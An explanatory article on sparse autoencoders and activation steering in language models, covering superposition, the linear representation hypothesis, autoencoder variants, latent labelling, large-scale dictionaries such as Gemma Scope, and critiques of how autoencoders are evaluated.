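# Sparse autoencoder features and activation steering in language models

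## What are activations, features and directions?

Sparse autoencoders and activation steering are techniques for working with the internal states of a language model, the long lists of numbers that the model computes between taking in a text and producing the next word. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that researchers train to rewrite those numbers as a sum of a few components, which they then try to name. Activation steering changes the numbers while the model runs, usually by adding a fixed vector, to change what the model writes. Both techniques come from interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. Both also rely on the idea that a concept such as "text in French" corresponds to a direction in the space of possible internal states.

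### From tokens to activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, and interpretability researchers tend to follow the description of transformers that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The model starts by looking up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each consisting of an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. An attention layer moves information from one token's position to another's, while an MLP works on each position separately. Neither layer replaces the vector it receives. It computes a new vector from the old one and adds the result back in, so what travels up the stack is a running total, the residual stream. For one token, after $\ell$ blocks, the total is

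$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{j=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}^{(j)} + \text{MLP}^{(j)}\right)$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the embedding and the other terms are whatever the layers have added so far. After the last block, a final step turns the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores give the probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. Researchers also call the single number that one neuron outputs an activation. In the residual stream, the list has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it produces about 96,000 of these lists for a prompt of a thousand tokens.

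Each activation depends only on the text up to and including its own token. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model's activations at the word "bar" are identical in both, because the words that distinguish the two meanings come later. Finding a concept in the activations therefore requires choosing a token as well as a layer.

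A person can't read meaning directly from the numbers, and there is no reason to expect a single entry in the residual stream, say entry 1,207, to track something recognisable. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, along with every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, and get a model that behaves exactly as before with entirely different entries. If the activations have readable parts, those parts can lie at any angle to the axes.

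### What a direction does

Suppose an activation had two entries instead of thousands, so that it could be plotted as a point at (3, 1). Suppose also that the direction for formal writing is an arrow of length one from the origin to (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of the point and the arrow measures how formal the text is. It is calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, which gives 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. This is how far the point lies from the origin, measured in the arrow's direction.

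Adding a multiple of the arrow pushes the activation towards formality. Adding it twice moves the point to (4.2, 2.6) and raises the reading by exactly 2, to 4.6. The effect on another concept's reading depends on the angle between its arrow and this one. A concept with the arrow (−0.8, 0.6), which is at a right angle to the formality arrow, keeps its reading of −1.8. A concept with the arrow (1, 0), which points partly the same way, rises from 3 to 4.2, even though the push was only meant to increase formality.

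The arithmetic works the same way in ten thousand dimensions, but it holds only at the layer where one adds the vector. Every later layer recomputes its own contribution from the altered total, and those computations are not linear. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note from Columbia University, makes this point against researchers who assume that the transformer's additive design guarantees that added vectors will have orderly effects. Because it doesn't, one has to test whether adding a vector for formality makes the model write more formally.

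Directions first became popular through word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language systems assigned to individual words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a point close to "queen", which suggested that there was a direction for gender. The effect was real but inconsistent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, scored 75% on analogy puzzles of this sort but below 30% on a larger and more varied collection.

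### Neurons and superposition

Neurons are the obvious place to look for meaningful directions in a transformer. A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP. It computes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes that through a non-linear function, and outputs a single number. It then adds that number times a fixed vector to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats each neuron as a small steering vector that the context switches on and off. Because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, the rotation argument doesn't apply to the space of neuron activations. The axes of that space are special, so it at least makes sense to ask what an individual neuron represents.

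Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in an image model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

The explanation that became popular was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is a property that researchers hypothesize the model represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that superposition can happen. They trained a tiny network to compress five made-up features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five features were active most of the time, the network kept the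 two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, the network stored more than two, in overlapping directions.

A two-dimensional example shows why rarity matters. Five features can be represented by arrows spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. A feature present at strength 1 then produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes these errors. This fails when two features are present and an absent one sits between them, because its false readings add up to 0.62 and 0.31 remains after the subtraction. If features are rare, this seldom happens, and the occasional error is worth accepting to store five features instead of two. The tradeoff is much better in spaces with thousands of dimensions, because they have room for far more nearly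 perpendicular directions than they have dimensions.

If real models represent features as overlapping directions that outnumber their neurons, researchers need to recover those directions rather than read single neurons. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to do this. In the small model with the neuron that responds to unrelated inputs, Anthropic's researchers used one to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

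Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, which is only one possible explanation for them, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. For instance, features could be at right angles to one another but not line up with individual neurons. Several researchers have recently returned to studying neurons with better tools. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong interpretation of the early image-model evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped collect. Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function when their positive and negative activations are considered separately.

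Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron fires both on a question about the Gospel writer John and on one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. It adds the token "John" both times, so it looks polysemantic only when judged by the inputs that activate it.

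Neurons are still an inconvenient unit for describing a whole model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its predictions to stay almost as good. Across Google's Gemma 3 models, the number ranged from about 14,000 in the smallest to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if each of those neurons had a clear label, there would be too many labels per token to be convenient. Superposition is best treated as the working assumption that led people to build sparse autoencoders, and it is now more in doubt than it was.

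### The linear representation hypothesis

Behind both techniques stands the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that concepts correspond to directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* it takes the form of an equation. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, and their directions are $W_1$ and $W_2$, the activation is

$$x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

Features can be arbitrarily complex. A model may need many layers of non-linear computation to work out that a text is sarcastic, but the hypothesis covers only how the model stores the result.

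Chris Olah, a co-author of that paper, later decided that its wording had conflated the claim that each feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he called the second claim much deeper and stated it as two rules. The first is composition as addition. The model represents a text that is feedback in an informal style by adding the vector for feedback to the vector for informal style. The second is intensity as scaling, which means that a feature's vector is longer when the feature is more strongly present, or perhaps when the model is more confident in it. A text that is probably, but not clearly, about Monday gets a shorter "Monday" vector than one that names the day.

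Steering depends on both rules, because it assumes that adding a vector adds a concept and that adding a larger multiple adds more of it. It is less clear how far the rules can be trusted. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all features are linear, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version already has counterexamples, and the weak one is so loose that it is hard to see what would refute it. They propose limiting each claim to one feature at one layer of one model, tested on a particular dataset. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructs vectors that break each rule and advises safety researchers not to build on either. Hewitt still grants that additive steering and tools that detect concepts using directions both work well. The rules are approximations that hold often enough to be useful, but researchers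 have to check them for each concept.

### Reading activations and changing them

A researcher with access to a model's activations can use a sparse autoencoder to decompose them into parts and examine those parts. The researcher can also change the activations, as in steering, and observe how the output changes.

The linear probe, the simplest tool for reading activations, is older than both sparse autoencoders and activation steering. It is a classifier that takes an activation $a$, computes a weighted sum $w \cdot a + b$, and labels the concept as present if the result is above zero. To get the weights $w$, a researcher picks a concept, collects activations from texts with and without it, labels them, and uses a standard training procedure to find the weights that best separate the two groups. These weights give a direction, and the probe's score is the dot product from the two-dimensional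 picture plus the constant $b$. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest thinking of a sparse autoencoder as a large set of linear probes without known labels, since researchers get the directions first and then have to work out which concepts they match.

A probe tests only for the distinction it is trained to make, so it can miss information that a model stores linearly in another form. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment on a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. The model stored the board linearly, with each disc coded relative to whose turn it was. Probes trained to tell black discs from white ones in its activations were 62–75% accurate, while probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99% at the fourth layer.

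Even a very accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the activation. The model might compute it and never use it. Changing the activation tests cause and effect. If adding the direction for a concept makes the concept appear in the output, then the direction has some influence on what the model does, though the model may not ordinarily use that direction to produce the concept.

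Steering should be judged against ordinary ways of changing a model's behaviour, the easiest of which is prompting. For a prompting baseline, Jørgensen and Hansen have one model write an instruction telling another to work a concept, such as baseball, into its responses, and then append the actual task, such as writing a poem. They remark that the comparison can seem unfair, since developers train these models specifically to follow instructions. That doesn't matter to someone who just wants a baseball poem, but the objection has more force when the aim is to learn what goes on inside the model.

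The other standard baseline is finetuning, which changes the model's weights by training it further on examples of the wanted behaviour. Researchers often use a variant called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which needs less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. A steering vector, by contrast, leaves the weights unchanged and stops acting as soon as researchers stop adding it.

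The choice between these tools now depends on what interpretability is for. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering towards directly solving AI safety problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components.

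The dispute over sparse autoencoders and steering is a narrower form of the same disagreement. Defenders of sparse autoencoders want a dictionary of features because researchers can train one without deciding in advance what to look for, so it may reveal concepts nobody thought to test. Critics answer that activations may not break down into discrete features at all, and that a researcher who already knows which behaviour to change can get a better direction directly from examples of it. But the directions in a dictionary can also be used for steering, so the two sides disagree partly about how to find a direction and partly about whether the aim is to understand a model or to control it.

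## How does a sparse autoencoder work, and what does it find?

To build a sparse autoencoder, researchers run a language model over a large amount of ordinary text, save the activations from one layer, and train a small network to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a long list called a dictionary. Unlike a linear probe, the network is trained without labelled examples, so the directions it learns have no names.

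Early papers used "feature" both for an entry in the dictionary and for a property that a model is thought to represent. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) called the entries "latents" instead. The separate word is useful because training a dictionary produces latents, but it takes further work to find out whether a latent matches a feature of the model.

### Taking an activation apart and rebuilding it

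The encoder, the first half of the network, takes in an activation $x$ and outputs one number for each latent. For latent $i$ the number is

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where $e_i$ is the latent's encoder vector, $b_i$ is a constant called the bias, and ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. This is a linear probe whose negative scores become zero. A latent with a value above zero is active, or "fires". The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

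$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, $c$ is a vector that is the same for every activation, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The dictionary normally has many times more latents than the activation has entries, but only a small fraction of the latents fire on any one token.

Each latent therefore has one vector for detecting something and another for writing it back. Jørgensen and Hansen follow the usual practice of treating the decoder direction as the latent's representation of a concept. The encoder vector may not point along the signal it detects, because it may have to cancel out other signals that overlap with it. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, made the two vectors identical, partly because they expected the vectors to be similar and partly to halve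 memory use. This worked well in the residual stream, but in MLP layers they kept more usable latents when they let the vectors differ.

Training adjusts the vectors and constants to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over the saved activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' values, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Training could bring this penalty close to zero without changing the reconstruction by making every $f_i$ tiny and every decoder direction enormous. Cunningham and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of each direction at one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) instead multiplied each latent's value by the length of its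 direction when calculating the penalty.

A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Researchers measure sparsity by L0, the average number of latents active on a token. Cunningham and colleagues looked for a bend in the tradeoff curve that would suggest a natural setting, but the curve was smooth. Researchers choose how sparse to make the decomposition, and the activations don't obviously determine the right level.

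### A worked case with three directions

Take an activation with two entries and three features. Their directions have length one and lie 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

Any two of these directions have a dot product of −0.5. Suppose training has found exactly these directions, all the constants are zero, and the encoder is the decoder's transpose, so each latent detects with the same vector it writes.

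If only feature 1 is present, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). The encoder computes 2 for latent 1 and −1 for each of the others. ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, and the decoder outputs 2 × $d_1$, which is (2, 0), an exact reconstruction of the activation.

If features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, the activation is their sum, (0.5, 0.87). Latent 1 gets 1 from its own feature and −0.5 from feature 2, so its value is 0.5. Latent 2 also ends up at 0.5, for the same reason, while latent 3 gets −1 and stays off. The right latents fire, but at half strength, so the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43), half the activation. With all three features present at strength 1, the directions cancel, the activation is (0, 0), and no latent fires.

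Doubling the encoder vectors would fix the case with two features, but the autoencoder would then reconstruct a single feature of strength 2 as 4, and no other fixed scaling works for both cases. The original encoder is still nearly always right if two features seldom occur together. In real activations, many latents can be active at once without much interference, because directions in thousands of dimensions can overlap far less than in this example.

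The example also shows why the loss needs a penalty. The three directions add up to zero, so increasing every latent by the same amount doesn't change the reconstruction. The latent values (2, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1) and (12, 10, 10) all reconstruct (2, 0) perfectly. Their penalties are $2\lambda$, $5\lambda$ and $32\lambda$, so (2, 0, 0), which has only one active latent, has the lowest loss of the three.

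Compressed sensing is the well-studied problem of recovering many numbers from fewer measurements, on the assumption that most of the numbers are zero. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) note that the exact version is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. They tried more sophisticated algorithms before settling on the autoencoder's quick, approximate encoder, partly because it could handle billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might extract features that the model itself cannot use. An autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so the features it can recover are closer to those the model could use.

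### What the variants change

The L1 penalty lowers the values of the latents that stay active. In the earlier example of a single feature of strength 2, if latent 1 has the value $f$, the loss is $(2 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 2 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the loss is 0.76 at $f = 1.8$ and 0.80 at the correct value of 2, so training moves $f$ toward 1.8. This bias is called shrinkage, and it affects real autoencoders too. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) kept the set of active latents fixed and searched for the values that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU autoencoders, these values tended to be higher than the original ones.

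Gao and colleagues avoided shrinkage with TopK, an activation function that keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Since this guarantees sparsity, the loss needs only the reconstruction error, and researchers can set L0 directly instead of tuning $\lambda$. But every token gets exactly $k$ latents, regardless of how much there is to represent. BatchTopK relaxes this by picking the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*).

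Another weakness of ReLU is that the bias determines both whether a latent fires and how strongly it fires. Suppose interference from other features gives a latent false readings of up to 0.5. A bias of −0.5 removes them, but it also reduces a genuine reading of 2 to 1.5. JumpReLU avoids this by giving each latent a threshold, setting readings below it to zero and leaving readings above it unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, a reading of 0.4 becomes 0 and a reading of 2 stays 2.

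Lieberum and colleagues pair JumpReLU with a penalty on the number of active latents rather than on the sum of their values. A latent adds the same penalty at strength 5 as at strength 1, so the penalty doesn't push active latents toward smaller values. The count is hard to train on because moving a threshold slightly usually doesn't change it. This means there is no useful slope to follow, so they use an approximate one.

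The Matryoshka variant addresses problems that arise as dictionaries grow. Bricken and colleagues found that larger dictionaries tend to split one latent into several more specific ones. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, while the dictionary of 4,096 had three and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Sparsity can also make a general latent stop firing in cases that a specific latent covers. If the "London" latent already includes the information that London is a city, using it alone is sparser than using it with the "city" latent, so the "city" latent may stop firing on London.

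Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, orders the latents and trains a small group at the start to reconstruct the activation alone. It trains successively larger groups, each containing the one before, to do the same, up to the full dictionary. The earliest latents have to stay general because they must reconstruct the activation without the specialised ones.

All these designs can waste capacity on dead latents, which never fire. In the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, about 65% of the 34 million latents were dead. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents by starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss.

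### Labelling the latents

Training produces a long list of numbered directions, one for each latent. To find out what latent 556 does, for example, a researcher can look at the texts on which it fires most strongly and guess. For thousands or millions of latents, researchers use language models to guess.

Cunningham and colleagues followed a procedure that researchers at OpenAI had developed for neurons. They recorded a latent's activity on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each and took the 20 fragments with the highest values. They gave GPT-4 five of these, with the latent's value on every token, and it wrote a description of what makes the latent fire. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's values on ten other fragments, five on which the latent fired strongly and five random ones. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual values, which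 is 1 for a perfect prediction and around 0 for a useless one.

Among the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, the label "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55 and "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which shows that a label can sound sensible without predicting when the latent activates.

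The scoring can also give high scores to labels that are too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores well because it covers every case in which the latent fires, even though the latent doesn't fire on most other appearances of the word. They expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

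Strongly activating texts are the easiest to explain, so Bricken and colleagues sampled texts from the whole range of a latent's activation values. One of them rated neurons and latents without knowing which were which, on a scale where a score above 8 meant that the neuron or latent seemed quite interpretable. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for latents. To test whether the labels also fitted effects on the output, they had a language model use each label to judge whether the latent or neuron would make a particular next token more likely. The model was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

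A latent's label fits its strong activity much better than its weak activity. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. That share was 25% when the latent was barely active and 98% when its activation was above 5. The latent did not fire on the Arabic prefix "al-" ("the"), where another latent fired instead.

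Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate, from 0 to 3, how well the labels of four chosen latents matched about 1,000 activations of each. They too found that the match got worse as the latents fired more weakly. They had no rigorous way to measure at scale how often a latent fails to fire when its concept is present. So a strongly firing latent is decent evidence that its labeled concept is present, but an inactive one is much weaker evidence that the concept is absent.

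Jørgensen and Hansen start with human labels and look for latents that match them. They take posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they compute the share of a post's tokens on which it fires, then check whether this share predicts the tag. A latent matches a tag well only if it fires on most posts with the tag and few without it, so labels that are too broad or too narrow score poorly. The method can label only latents that match a tag somebody has already used, which removes some of the appeal of training without labels.

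### From small models to production models

The two studies that brought sparse autoencoders to wide attention appeared within weeks of each other in autumn 2023. Cunningham and colleagues worked with the small open models Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and could train a dictionary in under an hour on a single graphics processor. In the early layers, their latents had far higher interpretability scores than individual entries of the residual stream, random directions, or directions found by older statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. They suspected that the labelling procedure was partly responsible, because it is based only on what makes a latent fire, and late latents may make more sense in terms of their effect on the output. One latent is easy to understand from both its input and its effect. It fires on apostrophes, and removing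 it mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" as the next token.

Bricken and colleagues used an even simpler model, with one layer and 512 neurons, but trained their sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activations and tried dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They wanted to show that researchers can use latents to find things that are practically invisible in the neurons. For example, one latent responded to Arabic, but the neuron whose activity best matched it responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part.

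Until May 2024, it was unclear whether sparse autoencoders would work on a model in commercial use. Templeton and colleagues then applied them to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. The best-known latent fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, although the researchers trained the autoencoder on text alone. When they clamped the latent at ten times its highest recorded value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

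Another latent tracks errors in code, and the researchers tested this label more thoroughly. The latent fires on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in walking directions in English. It also fires on division by zero, so it doesn't detect only typos. When the researchers forced the latent to a high value on correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they forced it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug.

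These interventions are better evidence than lists of matching texts because the researchers based their labels only on texts where the latents fire, and the labels then predicted the effects in contexts where the latents normally don't fire. But the researchers picked these latents because they were interesting or easy to interpret, so they may not be typical of the 34 million. In a random sample, Templeton and colleagues found that latents were considerably more interpretable than neurons. For 82% of the latents they checked, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent's activity.

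The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept gets its own latent depends heavily on how common it is in the training text. The researchers estimated that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents. Several latents can together represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For instance, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

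The following month, Gao and colleagues reported a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4, trained on 40 billion tokens. They mainly studied how autoencoders scale. Reconstruction error fell predictably as dictionaries got larger, but bigger language models needed more latents to reach the same error. To check the dictionaries' contents, they looked for the single latent that did best on each of 61 classification tasks, such as recognising sentiment or the language of a text. Performance improved throughout training, even though the autoencoders weren't trained on these tasks. However, they wrote that many of the random activations they looked at, especially for GPT-4, did not yet fit one clear concept.

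Outside researchers couldn't examine the activations of Claude or GPT-4. On 31 July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of dictionaries for models that anyone can download. It covers every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, including the outputs of the attention and MLP layers, and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders, each with between 16,000 and 1 million latents. Together they have more than 30 million latents, though many of these probably overlap. Training them took over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Jørgensen and Hansen used these dictionaries for their labelling.

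In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released a much larger successor, Gemma Scope 2, for all sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters for the project, and believed it was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab up to then. The autoencoders cover every layer and use Matryoshka training, which Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page credits with finding more useful concepts and fixing flaws. The release also includes transcoders, related networks that predict a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding a single activation.

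Each dictionary trained on a base model, which has only learned to continue text, now has a version adapted to the chat model that people talk to. This matters for safety research because much of the behaviour that worries people appears only after a model has learned to act as an assistant. However, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team had already made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

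### What the reconstruction leaves out

No dictionary rebuilds activations perfectly. A common measure of how close it gets is explained variance:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always guessing the average. The dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active per token, so as much as 35% could be missing. Korznikov and colleagues report about 85% for autoencoders they trained on smaller open models.

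A sparse autoencoder can score well on explained variance and sparsity even if its latents don't match anything in the model. Gao and colleagues point out that with unlimited latents, one could assign a separate latent to every possible activation. Reconstruction would then be perfect with just one latent active at a time, but we would learn nothing from the dictionary about how the model organises information.

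Explained variance also treats errors of the same size alike, whether or not the model uses the missing part. To measure how much the errors matter, researchers replace the original activation with the reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and see how much worse its predictions become. When Cunningham and colleagues did this at one layer of Pythia-70M, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so the model became far less certain of the next token.

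Bricken and colleagues compared the damage from replacing the MLP layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions to the damage from deleting those activations altogether. On this measure, their dictionary of 4,096 latents preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction, and a dictionary of 131,072 latents with a weak sparsity penalty preserved 94.5%.

Gao and colleagues argue that this comparison is too generous for the residual stream, because setting the residual stream to zero damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good next to it. Their GPT-4 autoencoder scored 98.2% by that method. They preferred to measure how much training compute a model with the same prediction loss would have needed, which was 10% of what GPT-4 had used. The 10% figure is much more informative about what the autoencoder misses, since most of the compute in training a large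 model goes into the last few percent of prediction quality.

How much a reconstruction harms the model's predictions depends on where it is inserted. In the Gemma 2 models, Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing the residual stream hurt predictions more than replacing the output of an attention or MLP layer, even though explained variance was similar across locations. They think this is because a single layer contributes only a small part of the residual stream's running total, so even a large error in its output is a small error in the total. An error in the residual stream itself affects everything that later layers can read.

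Larger dictionaries may never fully remove the error. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to their results, and the fit was substantially better when the curves included a minimum error that extra latents could not remove. They suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, or some other kind of structure that a sum of a few directions doesn't capture well. In GPT-4, replacing activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions did a lot of harm, which suggests that the error isn't all noise that the model ignores.

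Researchers can change a single latent without losing the information that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Jørgensen and Hansen, following Templeton and colleagues, calculate the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$ before they change the latent and add it back afterwards. This error still influences the model's output, but no latent represents it, so someone who monitors the model by reading its latents will not see it.

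## Are the features it finds the model's own?

Good reconstructions and sensible labels don't show that the model itself uses a dictionary's directions as units. Researchers can't check the dictionary against a list of the model's real features, because training produces weights but no record of what they represent. Some critics doubt that a definite list exists. Even if one does, researchers can only test a dictionary against it indirectly, and much of the debate about sparse autoencoders is about what those tests can establish.

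### Made-up activations with known features

One substitute is to use synthetic activations. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated them as the true features. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions, at varying strengths. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on the activations: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. They gave all four the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct L0 (20). Nobody knows these values for a real model.

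They scored the results by comparing each true feature with the closest decoder direction using cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length one. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

In the easier setting, every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. Since TopK succeeded, the activations must have contained enough information to find the features, so the other designs failed at a solvable problem. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's strict limit on how many latents each activation can use gives training less freedom to settle on a different decomposition.

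The other setting was more realistic, because a few features were common and most were rare. The most common appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, and almost all the features they found were among the more common ones. A dictionary for a real model that explained 71% of the variance would look respectable, but a researcher could not tell from that figure how many features it had missed.

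Real features are probably related to one another in ways that these random, independent ones were not, so the percentages don't carry over to language models. Korznikov and colleagues also think TopK's advantage is an artefact of the synthetic data, because TopK did not stand out in their tests on real activations. That conclusion seems premature, because they also argue that the scores from those tests cannot measure how many features an autoencoder has recovered.

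### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested the benchmarks on real activations. They trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values, mainly on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. These handicapped autoencoders should do badly on any benchmark that measures whether an autoencoder has found the model's features.

They restricted the autoencoders' training in three ways. With a frozen decoder, each latent keeps writing its initial random direction, and training adjusts only the encoder. With a frozen encoder, each latent keeps detecting along its initial random direction, and training adjusts only its threshold and what it writes. With a soft-frozen decoder, training can change the direction each latent writes, but that direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

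Besides explained variance, they used three common benchmarks. The interpretability score measures how well a latent's label predicts where the latent fires. Sparse probing measures how well the single best latent for a concept, such as positive sentiment, classifies texts. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering others. For example, after an edit to the activation for "Paris", the model should place the city in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

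The random baselines came very close to the fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But these figures take the best baseline for each benchmark, and no single baseline did that well on everything. The results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma 2 show the differences:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
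|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A good score on these benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's features. In sparse probing, for example, there are 73,728 latents to choose from in this dictionary, so some latent will track a given topic by luck.

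The fully trained latents may still be features. If someone can pass an exam by guessing, the exam is bad, but others who passed may know the subject. Korznikov and colleagues make the same distinction and describe their result as a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders.

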